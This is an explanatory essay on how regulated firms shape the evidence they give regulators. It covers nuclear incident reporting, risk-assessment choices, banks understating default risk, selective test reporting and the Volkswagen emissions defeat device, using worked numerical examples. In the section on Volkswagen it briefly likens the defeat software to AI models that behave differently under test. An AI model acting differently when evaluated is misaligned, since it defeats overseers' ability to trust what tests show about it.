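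*The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* (Bizet, Bonev and Leveque, 2020), a later version of the study, uses records going back to 1978 and again finds better compliance with reporting rules and little or no direct effect on safety. According to the 2017 version, its data can't distinguish managers who report more of what they know from managers who look harder for problems. Either would give the safety authority more information, but only looking harder would mean less strategic ignorance.

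The 2017 version also estimates that dividing the same total budget equally among the commissions would have raised the 2014 average from 11.9 to 13.6 reports per reactor. Anyone who judged safety by the number of reports would have wrongly concluded that it was 14% worse, and people could make the same mistake with incident counts from AI companies.

A second measure can make incident counts easier to interpret. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen) finds that US nuclear plants farther from the regulator's regional office have more safety incidents and that their employees are less well trained for emergencies. The training data make it more plausible that the distant plants are less safe, not just more willing to report incidents.

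### What zero reports mean

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 plants. Half are safe and average one incident a year, and half are dangerous and average four. Four plants in five are candid and report every incident, while the rest are secretive and report none. If incidents happen independently, a candid safe plant has a 37% chance of reporting nothing in a year, and a candid dangerous plant has a 2% chance.

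The regulator should draw different conclusions from a year without reports depending on which plants are secretive. The table compares two cases, each with 200 secretive plants.

| | Secrecy equally common among safe and dangerous plants | All secretive plants are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plants with no reports | 147 candid + 100 secretive = 247 | 184 candid |
| Dangerous plants with no reports | 7 candid + 100 secretive = 107 | 5 candid + 200 secretive = 205 |
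| Chance that a plant with no reports is dangerous | 30% | 53% |

Before seeing any reports, the regulator estimates a 50% chance that a plant is dangerous. In the first case, receiving no reports lowers that chance to 30% but raises the chance that the plant is secretive from 20% to 56%. In the second case, a plant with no reports is slightly more likely to be dangerous than the average plant. The second case may be more realistic where dangerous plants have more to lose by reporting.

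A year with no reports is more suspicious where incidents are common. No reactor in the French data reported fewer than two events in a year. If a reactor averaged 13 events a year and reported all of them, the chance of a year with no reports would be less than one in 300,000.

If a regulator inspects only the firms that report nothing, a firm hiding a serious violation could avoid inspection by reporting a trivial one. Kaplow and Shavell address this in a version of their model where violations differ in severity. The regulator inspects silent firms most often, firms that confess to minor violations less often, and firms that confess to the most serious violations not at all. Suppose the fine for confessing is 10 for a cracked pipe and 4 for a dripping valve, and the most a firm can pay in total is 50. The regulator then needs to inspect silent firms 20% of the time and firms that report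 a dripping valve 13% of the time. A firm that reports the valve to hide the crack pays 4 and risks another 46, so it expects to pay about 10, the same as if it had confessed to the crack.

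## Risk estimates made by the regulated firm

A firm that understates a risk may leave no evidence, unlike a firm that hides a chemical spill. If an operator puts the chance of a serious reactor accident at 1 in 100,000 a year when it is really 1 in 10,000, the reactor will still almost certainly run for its whole life without such an accident. The regulator therefore has to examine the calculation to catch the error.

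### Where the analyst has a choice

Nuclear engineers calculate accident rates with a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would then have to fail for the reactor's core to be damaged, and multiply the probabilities. They then add up the results for every sequence of failures to get the core damage frequency.

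Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years and has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time. If both fail, the core is damaged. If the failures are independent, both generators fail 0.04% of the time, and the core damage frequency is 0.05 × 0.0004, or 2 in 100,000 a year. The table shows how this result changes under other assumptions.

| Analyst's assumptions | Core damage frequency, per 100,000 years |
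|---|---|
| Generators fail independently, 2% of the time | 2 |
| Generators fail independently, 3% of the time | 4.5 |
| One generator failure in 50 has a cause that disables both | 3.9 |
| One generator failure in 10 has a cause that disables both | 11.6 |
| Independent failures, plus a flood every 10,000 years that damages the core | 12 |

The plant's records may not show which row is right. Even if a generator has started in all of its last 100 tests, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Failures that disable both generators are even rarer, and nobody has records of a flood that comes once in 10,000 years. An analyst who leaves the flood out in effect gives it a probability of zero.

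A common international target is a core damage frequency below 10 per 100,000 years, so the plant passes in three rows and fails in two. Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026) write in *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* that operators may lean towards optimistic models, while regulators tend to insist on pessimistic ones. Japanese operators already report frequencies of 0.1 to 1 per 100,000 years. If the regulator set a strict target of 0.1 per 100,000 years, Zheng and colleagues fear that operators would tailor their results to meet it, consciously or not. The Japanese regulator mostly comments on operators' assessments in general terms and does little independent checking.

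In the United States, a lower risk estimate can let a nuclear plant run longer while safety equipment is out of service. Kee and Johnson (2016) describe how this works in *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications*. If the plant may add at most 1 in 100,000 to its chance of core damage, and losing the equipment adds risk at a rate of 2 in 10,000 a year, the plant has 18 days to make the repair. If its analysts halve the estimated rate, it gets 30 days, the maximum allowed.

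The benefit to the plant may be small. Kee and Johnson list nine shutdowns since 2006 that operating rules required, and this scheme could have prevented only two. They also argue that owners have little reason to spend more on risk assessment than the law requires. A site with two reactors already spends about $1 million a year on it. Neither paper measures how often nuclear operators understate their risk, and the best evidence on understatement comes from banks.

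### When an honest estimate pays

Suppose a high-risk firm that admits its risk has to pay 10 for repairs. If it claims to be low-risk, it pays nothing unless the regulator audits the claim. In that case, it pays 10 for the repairs plus a penalty of 40. If the audit probability is a, a false claim costs 50a on average, so honesty pays when

10 ≤ a × (10 + 40), or a ≥ 0.2.

This is the truth-telling condition. For a repair cost R and a penalty F, it becomes a ≥ R/(R + F). Kaplow and Shavell derived the same inequality for confessions, with a reduced fine in place of the repair cost. The regulator needs to audit only "low" reports, because a low-risk firm gains nothing by claiming to be high-risk. If 100 of 1,000 firms are high-risk, the regulator audits 180 of the 900 "low" reports, or 20%.

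The table shows how the required audit probability changes in less favourable conditions. In the last column, the firm pays for its repairs in five yearly instalments of 2, and the audit comes after three years. A firm caught at that point has already saved 6, and pays only the remaining 4 plus the penalty.

| Penalty | Audits find every false claim | Audits find half of false claims | Firm keeps a gain of 6 before the audit |
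|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 40% | 23% |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | 53% |
| 5 | 67% | impossible | impossible |

A penalty may be low because the law caps it or because the firm cannot pay more. The regulator can compensate with more audits, within limits. When the firm keeps a gain G from the period before discovery, the condition is a ≥ R/(R − G + F). If the penalty F is smaller than G, the firm profits even if the regulator audits every report.

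Errors that auditors miss are likely to be the biggest problem with risk estimates. In the generator example, an auditor who suspects that one failure in ten disables both machines has to show that the plant was wrong to assume one in fifty. With a penalty of 40, even auditing every report will not deter false claims if audits find fewer than 20% of them. The regulator would do better to make audits more thorough than more frequent.

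### Designing rules that firms answer truthfully

Bier and Lin point out that, because of the revelation principle, the analyst does not have to predict every possible lie. The principle states that for any set of rules, and any equilibrium in which firms misreport however they like, there is another set of rules under which truthful reporting is an equilibrium and every firm is treated as it was under the original rules.

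To prove this, suppose plants with a true risk of 3% a year report 2% and get a licence without conditions. The regulator could instead announce that plants reporting 3% will get the same licence. Those plants would then have no reason to lie, and nothing else would change. The same substitution works for every risk level.

The analyst can therefore ignore all rules that lead firms to lie and look for the best rule that satisfies the truth-telling conditions. With ten risk levels there are 90 of these conditions, one for each pairing of a firm's true level with a different level it might claim. The principle does not imply that firms tell the truth under existing rules, or that truthful reports make anyone safer. In the example, the 3% plants report honestly only because the regulator has given up asking them to improve. The principle also assumes that the regulator keeps its word once it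 knows which plants have a 3% risk.

In Lin's model of firms with any level of risk, the regulator announces a rule that includes a more lenient standard for firms that disclose that they exceed the ordinary standard. Lin works out what firms would disclose under each possible rule, then looks for the best rule for the regulator and compares it with direct monitoring.

In a simple version with invented numbers, the ordinary standard is a risk of 2% a year, and each percentage point of improvement costs a firm 10. The regulator audits 10% of the firms that don't disclose their risk, and a violator it catches has to meet the standard and pay a penalty of 40. A firm with a risk of 2.4% discloses, because that costs it 4, compared with an average of 4.4 if it stays silent. A firm with a risk of 4% stays silent, because disclosing would cost it 20 and silence costs only 6 on average. The most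 dangerous firms stay silent because meeting the standard would cost them the most.

If firms that disclose only have to reduce their risk to 2.5%, every firm with a risk of up to 3% discloses. When violators' risks are spread evenly between 2% and 4%, the share that disclose rises from 22% to 50%, so the regulator needs 36% fewer audits of violators. Total risk reduction falls by about 5% because firms that disclose reduce their risk by less.

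Economists had studied similar problems in finance. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) explains Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly verification, in which an investor funds an entrepreneur who alone sees her income. The investor can pay to check it. The best contract resembles a loan, and the investor checks only when the entrepreneur reports a low income. An entrepreneur who owes 110 has no reason to hide an income of 150, because she would owe 110 anyway, but she might want to claim she earned 60.

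In safety regulation, a claim of low risk is like a report of low income. A regulator that followed Townsend's contract literally would audit all 900 "low" reports in the earlier example. Kim Border and Joel Sobel showed in 1987 how an investor can check reports at random, and gave examples in which the best contract combines rare checks with large rewards for people whose reports turn out to be true.

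Rewards can replace some audits. Suppose every firm that claims to be low-risk pays a fee of 8, which it gets back if an audit confirms the claim. A false claim now costs 8 + 50a, so an audit probability a of 4% is enough to deter it, and the regulator carries out 36 audits instead of 180. But honest low-risk firms pay about 7.7 each on average, almost as much as high-risk firms pay for repairs. An investor wants the money, but a safety regulator may not want to charge safe firms so much.

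### Regulators that cannot promise to audit

If every firm is honest, a regulator that decides each time whether to audit has no reason to do so, as in the inspection game. Ahmadzadeh studies which promises a regulator most needs to be able to keep.

The regulator in this model sets a pollution limit for a firm, but only the firm knows how clean its technology is. Dirty firms cannot operate under a strict limit, so cleaner firms have an incentive to claim that they are dirty too. The regulator cannot use fines or subsidies, and the firm can refuse any limit and close.

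A regulator that can commit to both limits and inspections gives the cleanest firms a common limit without inspecting them, inspects firms in the middle at random, and rejects the dirtiest. If an inspection confirms a firm's report, the regulator rewards the firm with a looser limit. A firm that lied would never receive this reward, so the reward encourages honesty with little downside. But after the inspection, the regulator would rather keep the limit tight, so firms will not believe the promise unless something binds the regulator to it.

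If the regulator can commit to limits but not to inspections, it can announce that, without an inspection, any firm asking for a loose limit will get a limit so strict that the firm would close. The regulator then has a reason to inspect, because it would otherwise lose the benefit of the firm's output. But it has to inspect every such firm, not a random sample. A regulator that can commit only to inspections does no better, and sometimes does worse, because it may have to inspect some very dirty firms that it would prefer to turn away.

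A safety regulator could apply the same idea by holding a plant to the strictest operating conditions until someone has checked its risk estimate. This would work less well if the public depended on the plant's electricity, because the government might not let the plant stay closed. Ahmadzadeh also assumes that an inspection reveals the firm's type perfectly, but an official could carry out the promised inspection and still approve a flawed risk model.

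### Default values

Regulators can also penalize uncertainty by setting pessimistic default values. A default value is a figure that the regulator prescribes for analysts who have no good data of their own. Default values save work for both the regulator and the firm, and pessimistic ones give the firm a reason to collect data.

Suppose the pumps at three plants fail 1%, 3% and 5% of the time, and regulators treat a plant more leniently if it reports a lower failure rate. If plants can use a default value of 3% instead of their own data, only the plant with the 1% rate submits its data. The average reported rate is then 2.3%, although the true average is 3%. If the default is 5%, the plants with 1% and 3% rates submit their data, and the reported average is correct.

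A pessimistic default also counters strategic ignorance. In the earlier buried-tank example, a firm that considered only fines would not pay 1.5 for a survey. If the regulator treated every unsurveyed tank as leaking and charged its owner 9.9, the firm would pay for the survey because it has a 70% chance of sparing the firm that charge.

But collecting data costs money. Suppose a study of the pumps costs 4 and each percentage point off the estimate is worth 1.5 to the plant. With a default of 5%, the plant with a 3% failure rate would gain only 3 from a study, so it reports the default. It may then spend money on its pumps that would have made the plant safer if spent elsewhere. A plant could also run several studies and submit only the most favourable.

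Pessimistic values in a risk estimate do not encourage plants to collect better data if they cannot afford to. About 50 US plants have adopted or are adopting a fire-safety standard that involves a detailed risk assessment. According to Kee and Johnson, who present the industry's view, the official method calls for high estimates of how often fires start and how far they spread. The work can cost a plant more than $6 million, and most of the industry believes that the results greatly overstate the risk.

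Zheng and colleagues propose a different incentive for Japan. Each operator would set a target below its own current risk estimate, and the regulator would reset the targets at reviews every ten years. An operator could no longer satisfy the regulator by reporting a number below a fixed threshold, but it would gain by overstating its risk at the start. An operator whose plant has a true figure of 4 could report 6, accept a target of 5, and meet it without changing anything. To guard against this, the proposal also requires operators to commit to physical improvements.

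### Banks that estimate their own risks

A fixed-risk model implies that a bank would give the same estimate of a borrower's risk whether or not the estimate affected the bank's costs. Banking is a good place to test this because many banks lend to the same firms, and enough borrowers default for researchers to compare estimates with outcomes.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses first. Banks usually want to hold less capital than regulators would like. Under international rules (Basel II), which Germany introduced in 2007, a large bank can use its own estimate of each borrower's chance of default within a year to calculate how much capital it must hold. Other banks use mostly fixed percentages.

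*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses German central bank records from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 chose the new approach, which tied required capital to a bank's own risk estimates. Supervisors had to approve each bank's models one loan portfolio at a time, which could take five years. In the meantime, these banks also estimated default risk for loans still under the old approach, where the estimate had no effect on capital. Some firms had borrowed from two banks, only one of which could reduce its required capital by giving the firm a low risk estimate.

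Banks' risk estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when the estimates determined how much capital the bank had to hold. At a typical risk level, this reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. The table compares all the loans from these 45 banks.

| | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not determine capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
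| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Average loss rate | 0.51% | 0.49% |

The banks charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew those loans were risky. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

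The financial crisis could have made honest estimates too low, but it should have affected both groups of loans. The order in which supervisors approved the models does not explain the result either, because they approved the better models first, and those models separated good borrowers from bad ones more accurately. Understatement was also greatest where banks gained most from it, for example at banks with little spare capital.

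When an existing loan moved to the new approach, its risk estimate did not change significantly, so the banks do not seem to have simply rewritten their numbers. But by 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated risk by about 1 percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Loan officers may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions of a borrower, or banks may have lent more to firms that looked safer in the model than they were. Behn and colleagues say that their study is not about outright fraud. A bank can game its estimate without writing down a number it believes is false, like the engineer who stops looking for errors once his result is low enough.

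German supervisors had in effect made the lower capital requirement conditional on an inspection, much as Ahmadzadeh suggests. Banks still understated their risk, probably because a bank could have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors could not find every choice that favoured the bank.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares the risk estimates that banks sharing in the same loan gave to US regulators. The data cover 15 very large banks, some of them foreign, and 7,569 borrowers from 2010 to 2013. Measured against the median estimate for each loan, one bank's estimates of default risk were on average 25% lower and another's were on average 69% higher.

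Banks with less capital reported lower risks, by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point less in their main capital ratio. Across whole portfolios, estimates from low-capital and high-capital banks could differ by as much as 1 percentage point. Plosser and Santos calculate that a gap of that size could change the capital requirement on a typical loan by a third.

Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time and found that its risk estimates fell when its capital ratio fell, which suggests that low-capital banks are not simply more optimistic than others. The link was stronger for large loans, where the bank has more to gain, and for loans to private companies, which outsiders know less about. The estimates of low-capital banks also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, so the banks may have set prices using information they left out of their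 reports.

Plosser and Santos did not check the banks' estimates against actual defaults, so their comparison shows which banks reported lower risks than others but not which estimates were accurate. Some of the banks were still in a trial period and their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements, although they already had a reason to develop favourable models. The published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reports the same main pattern.

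Plosser and Santos note that US rules specified no penalty for a model that performed badly. Under the truth-telling condition, if there is no penalty and a bank gains anything from understating its risk before it is caught, honesty is less profitable at every audit rate. They recommend adding a penalty, but warn against basing it on how far a bank's estimates differ from those of other banks. A bank might then report what it expects other banks to report, and the regulator would miss an understatement they all shared.

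Banks also estimate the risk of their trading in shares, currencies and other assets. US banks held about $2 trillion in such portfolios in 2017, according to *Banks Next Top Model* (2022). Each bank reports a "value at risk", a daily loss it expects to exceed only rarely, such as one day in a hundred. Regulators multiply this figure by a number that is higher if the bank's losses exceeded its estimate too often in the past year.

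This penalty can be too small. Suppose the multiplier rises from 3 to 4 after too many such losses. A bank with a true value at risk of 100 should hold 300 in capital. If it reports 70, it holds 210 at first and 280 after the multiplier rises, which is still less than the 300 an honest bank would hold.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, find that when a bank's capital falls, its losses exceed its own estimates substantially more often in the next quarter. A first draft, *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2014), reported a threefold increase for a one-standard-deviation fall in capital. A sudden market crisis could produce the same pattern by reducing capital and making honest estimates too low. Begley and colleagues therefore also examined a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of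 underreporting jumps, and found further evidence that the underreporting was deliberate. It was especially frequent when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need accurate figures.

Colliard (2013) argues in *Rational blinders* that raising capital requirements for all banks to offset optimistic risk estimates can backfire. In the paper's model, stricter requirements reduce lending, which leads more banks to adopt optimistic risk models.

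Supervisors can instead compare estimates with outcomes, which is called backtesting. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a European Banking Authority staff paper, notes that supervisors usually do this for one bank at a time and rarely publish the results. Backtesting is still a much better check than nuclear regulators have, because loan defaults are far more common than reactor accidents. The German banks had over 50,000 loans under the new approach in 2008, and more than 1,000 of those borrowers would default in a typical year. If 400 reactors each had a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, there would be one core damage accident every 250 years on average.

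### When a risk assessment teaches a firm what it can get away with

Requiring a firm to study its own risks can also change its behaviour. After the financial crisis, US states began to require large insurers to assess all their major risks together, including the risk of breaking regulations. *Can Enhanced Risk Information Increase Misconduct?* (Hills, Hribar and Krupa, 2025) tests whether insurers then broke the rules less often, using data on 139 listed insurers from 2007 to 2019. States adopted the requirement in different years from 2013 and exempted insurers with less than $500 million in annual premiums, so the researchers could compare insurers subject to the requirement with those that were exempt or not yet covered.

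After the requirement took effect, the chance that an insurer had at least one insurance violation in a year rose by 6.5 percentage points. These violations include overcharging customers and miscalculating claims, both of which can make money for the insurer. Other violations, such as breaches of workplace rules, did not increase.

Hills and colleagues suggest that managers had overestimated the consequences of getting caught. Under the truth-telling condition, a manager who thinks the penalty is 100 will be honest if the audit probability is at least 9%. If a risk assessment then shows that the penalty is only 40, the audit probability must be at least 20% to keep the manager honest. With a 10% audit probability, the assessment would therefore make an honest manager dishonest. The researchers obtained one insurer's assessment, which rated a regulatory problem as moderately likely but low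 in impact.

The increase in violations probably did not come from the assessments helping regulators find existing ones, because insurers send a summary only to the main state that oversees them, and the clear increase came in other states. Violations began to rise about two years after the requirement and stayed higher for more than five years, so a brief rise in self-reporting does not explain the increase. It occurred among insurers with earlier violations and among complex insurers, whose managers probably had the most to learn from the assessments.

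The study cannot show what managers believed before or after the assessments, and one of its results suggests another cause for the increase in misconduct. The increase was concentrated among insurers that reduced their overall risk after the requirement, so managers may have been trying to replace profits from riskier investments they had given up.

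## Selected evidence and behaviour that changes under test

A firm can mislead its regulator without stating anything false. It can run a test many times and submit only the best result, much as a bank can choose a favourable risk model. It can also sell a product that performs well only during the test. How much a firm gains by withholding evidence depends on what the regulator infers when evidence is missing.

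### Silence as bad news

Suppose four plants have serious release rates of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% a year. Each has a study that proves its rate, and each wants the regulator to believe the rate is low. If none submits its study, the regulator can only assume the average, 2.5%, so the two safest plants gain by submitting theirs. The regulator then knows that the other two plants average 3.5%, so the 3% plant submits its study too, and the regulator can infer that the last plant's rate is 4%.

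Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that a seller does best to tell buyers everything about quality, because they assume the worst quality consistent with what he tells them. For example, if a closed box can hold up to 100 apples and the seller promises at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Grossman studied a monopolist who would never deal with the same customers again, since that seller has the strongest motive to mislead. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about what he called games of persuasion, and suggested a regulated firm and its regulator as possible players.

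In Grossman's model, a law that requires disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. This result depends on premises that often fail in safety regulation. Lies have to be impossible or easy to detect, which is true of a count of apples but not of a forecast of a plant's releases over the next fifty years. Disclosure also has to be cheap, and the other side has to understand it. Grossman mentions a doctor who couldn't explain his contribution to ulcer research without giving the patient years of medical training. Finally, the regulator must be willing to treat a firm that discloses nothing as the worst of its kind. Pessimistic default values make this a rule. Without such a rule, an official may hesitate to close a plant because of a study he hasn't seen.

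Grossman shows that a full warranty can replace disclosure when buyers can't verify quality but can easily see a breakdown. Buyers suspect lower quality if a seller offers less. A safety regulator could similarly ask a firm to promise to pay for all the damage from any accident, which would cost a dangerous firm more than a safe one. The promise means little if the damage could exceed everything the firm owns.

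The argument also works only if the regulator knows the firm has evidence. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that managers can hide bad news if investors aren't sure whether the managers have any news. For plants, suppose a large industry has equal numbers at each of the four release rates, and some plants at every rate have no study.

| Share of plants without a study | Plants that gain by hiding a study | Release rate the regulator infers from silence |
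|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 4% |
| 10% | those with a rate of 4% | 3.5% |
| 50% | those with a rate of 3% or 4% | 2.8% |

In the last row, the regulator treats a 4% plant as though its rate were 2.8%. Plants that really have no study also lose slightly, because their true average is 2.5%. Requiring every plant by law to do a study would stop this, since no plant could then claim to have none. So when the regulator doesn't know which plants have evidence, requiring it achieves more than a law against lying alone.

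A firm's ability to hide results also affects how much it tests. A firm that can hide bad results may test repeatedly until it gets a good one, unlike the tank owner who preferred not to look for a leak.

### Ten attempts and one pass

Suppose an unsafe system passes a safety test one time in five. If the firm runs the test ten times, the probability that the system passes at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. The firm can then truthfully report that the system passed.

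The table compares this with a safe system that passes nine times in ten. The last column assumes that half of all systems are safe and that every firm makes the same number of attempts and reports any pass.

| Attempts | Chance that an unsafe system passes at least once | Chance that a safe system passes at least once | Chance that a system with a reported pass is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 82% |
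| 3 | 49% | 99.9% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | almost 100% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | almost 100% | 53% |

When a firm runs a test ten times in private and reports only a pass, the regulator learns almost nothing from it. If the regulator saw all ten results, it could easily distinguish a safe system, which would pass about nine times, from an unsafe one, which would pass about twice.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If a test always gives the same result, the firm has to change something between attempts, such as the operating conditions or the system itself. A firm that fixes a fault after each failure and passes on the tenth attempt isn't necessarily gaming the test. It may have made its system safer, or it may have removed only the faults that the test detects. A regulator that sees only the pass has no reason to investigate which of these happened.

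Requiring three passes in a row helps, because an unsafe system has only a 0.8% chance of achieving them, and ten hidden rounds of three tests raise that to 7.7%. But a safe system fails a round 27% of the time, so honest firms will want to repeat it too. The regulator could instead make firms register each test before they run it. It would then know how many results to expect and could count any missing result as a failure, which restores the pressure to disclose in Grossman's model.

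### When the best result is still informative

A regulator that knows how many tests a firm ran can allow for the firm reporting only its best result. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) find in *Strategic Sample Selection* that the best of several results can be more or less informative than a single result drawn at random, depending on the role of luck in the scores.

In the simplest version of their model, a score is

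x = θ + ε,

where θ is the true quality and ε is luck. If F is the probability distribution of luck in one test, the luck in the best of k tests has the distribution Fᵏ. Suppose a safe system has a θ of 2 and an unsafe one a θ of 0, and the regulator approves any system that scores above a pass mark. The table compares normally distributed luck, which follows the bell curve, with exponentially distributed luck, which produces very high scores more often.

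| Luck | What the firm does | Pass mark | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Runs one test | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| Normal | Reports the best of ten, and the regulator knows | 2.6 | 5% | 4% |
| Normal | Reports the best of ten, and the regulator assumes one test | 1.0 | 82% | almost none |
| Exponential | Runs one test | 2.0 | 14% | none |
| Exponential | Reports the best of ten, and the regulator knows | 3.9 | 19% | 20% |

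When luck in the tests is normally distributed, selection makes the regulator's decisions much better. Very high scores are so rare that the best of ten tends to fall in a narrow range, with a standard deviation of 0.59 instead of 1 for a single test. The regulator raises the pass mark to allow for the inflation and gets a more precise measurement. When luck is exponentially distributed, the best score depends heavily on one very lucky test, and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.24.

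Di Tillio and colleagues prove that for a single reported score, more selection always helps the evaluator if the logarithm of −log F is concave, and always harms it if that logarithm is convex. The only distribution on the boundary is the Gumbel distribution, F(ε) = exp(−exp(−ε)). The best of k draws from it has the same distribution as one draw plus log k. The regulator subtracts log k, so the extra tests have no effect except their cost to the firm.

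The conclusion depends on how the firm selects the results it shows. If luck is normally distributed, showing the best of ten results helps the regulator, but Di Tillio and colleagues find that truncation, where the regulator sees only results beyond a cutoff, harms it. The regulator also needs scores, because a pass alone doesn't show how far above the pass mark the system scored.

The third row of the table shows what happens when the regulator gets the number of tests wrong. In the model, an evaluator who can't see this number still infers it correctly from the firm's incentives. To do the same, a real regulator would need to know what each test costs the firm and what approval is worth to it. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment on a similar game, in which researchers could select their samples. Participants playing researchers behaved as the theory predicts, but those playing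 evaluators departed from it significantly, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample. This suggests that the theory is less reliable about evaluators than about researchers.

### Choosing when to stop

Firms can influence a decision through testing even when the regulator sees every result. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies an applicant, such as a drug company, that pays for research and decides when to stop. The applicant gains from any approval, but the regulator gains only from approving a good product.

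Suppose approving a good product is worth 1 to the regulator and approving a bad one costs it 4. If q is the probability that the product is good, approval is worth

q − 4(1 − q),

which is positive when q is above 80%. Everyone starts with a q of 40%, and each public result raises or lowers it.

If the firm can apply only once and the regulator must then permanently approve or reject the product, the firm stops as soon as q reaches 80%, because more research could only hurt its chances. If research were free and delay cost nothing, the firm would continue until q reached either 80% or zero. It would get approval half the time, because these final probabilities must average to the starting 40%. One in five approved products would be bad, so the regulator's 80% estimate would be correct. But the regulator's average gain from approvals would be zero, so only the firm would benefit from the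 research.

A regulator that can send the firm back for more evidence will demand more than 80%, since it doesn't pay for the research. But the firm then has less reason to continue after disappointing results, so it gives up sooner. The table shows this trade-off, using invented points at which the firm gives up.

| Probability needed for approval | Probability at which the firm gives up | Good products abandoned | Bad products approved |
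|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% (research is free) | 0% | 17% |
| 80% | 20% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 30% | 63% | 1% |

Henry and Ottaviani show that a regulator does better if it can commit in advance to a standard somewhat lower than the one it would later want to apply, because the firm then continues its research for longer. The firm is also better off than when the regulator can keep asking for more evidence. The commitment is hard to keep because the regulator would like to raise the standard once good results have come in.

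These arrangements roughly follow the history of US drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, companies largely decided when to start selling a drug, and doctors and patients decided whether to use it. A 1938 law required companies to submit safety data, and the Food and Drug Administration gradually gained the power to demand more. Amendments in 1962 moved the agency towards setting its standard before research begins.

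If research is free and delay does no harm, society does best if the regulator commits in advance, because the regulator can then insist on near certainty. If research is expensive or delay is harmful, Henry and Ottaviani find that giving the firm a single chance to apply can be better, even though more bad products are approved. Social welfare here includes the firm's profit and research costs, and the result assumes the regulator's loss from a bad approval includes all the harm. If that loss were 999 times the gain from a good approval, the regulator would require a 99.9% probability that the product is good, even under the arrangement most favourable to the firm.

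None of this would change if the firm kept its results private until it applied, as long as it could prove them and the regulator could see how long the research had lasted. Few favourable results from a long project would then look bad. If the regulator couldn't see how long the research had lasted, it would be in the same position as one that sees a single passed test without knowing how many attempts came before it.

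### A car that recognised the test

In the cases discussed so far, the firm chooses which evidence the regulator receives, but each test measures how the product normally behaves. On 18 September 2015, the EPA sent Volkswagen a notice of violation about diesel cars whose software could recognise the official emissions test. Volkswagen had sold nearly half a million of these cars in the United States since 2008.

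The test follows a fixed, published pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. According to the notice, the software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the emission controls worked fully. On the road, the software weakened them, and emissions of nitrogen oxides were 10 to 40 times the permitted level. A rule that relies on one predictable test lets a manufacturer comply only when tested, just as a public calendar for air monitors does. A similar problem arises with AI models that behave differently under test.

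In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported high emissions after driving two Volkswagen models on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions. Road tests leave room for such excuses because traffic, weather and driving style vary. The company recalled cars that December, but California's regulator tested some of them again and found little improvement. Volkswagen didn't admit what the software did until it became clear that the two agencies wouldn't certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The agencies had in effect treated the missing explanation as bad news, as the buyers in Grossman's model would have.

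In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. The US Department of Justice said then that Volkswagen employees had misled regulators and customers about a software update in 2014. It said they had described the update as a way to improve durability and emissions, although they knew it switched off the emission controls more quickly outside the test.

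### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

A carmaker can make a car do better in a laboratory than on the road by taping over gaps in the bodywork or fitting tyres that roll more easily, without any secret software. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, studied gaming of the European Union's carbon emission ratings, which regulators use to set limits for carmakers. They compared the ratings with fuel purchases by tens of thousands of drivers.

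The performance gap is the percentage by which fuel use on the road exceeds the official figure. A constant gap would do little harm, since the ratings would still show how much cars had improved. But the gap grew after the EU introduced its policy. It averaged more than 50% for cars of the 2014 model year, according to *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*, a summary of the research on the Cato Institute's website. About 65% of the improvement measured in the laboratory since the policy began was false.

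An invented example shows how a growing gap produces such a figure. Suppose a car's official fuel use falls from 6 to 4.5 litres per 100 kilometres, while the gap between official and on-road fuel use rises from 10% to 35%. Its on-road fuel use then falls from 6.6 to 6.075 litres. The official figure improved by 1.5 litres and the on-road figure by 0.525, so 65% of the official improvement didn't occur on the road.

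If the same pattern held across Europe, the difference between apparent and actual emission reductions cost $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, at a social cost of $40 per ton of carbon. Drivers could have contributed to the gap by driving faster or using more air conditioning, but a change in their habits is a less likely explanation because the rise was similar for all carmakers and remained after the researchers controlled for various other factors. The similarity across carmakers also suggests that the problem wasn't confined to one dishonest company.

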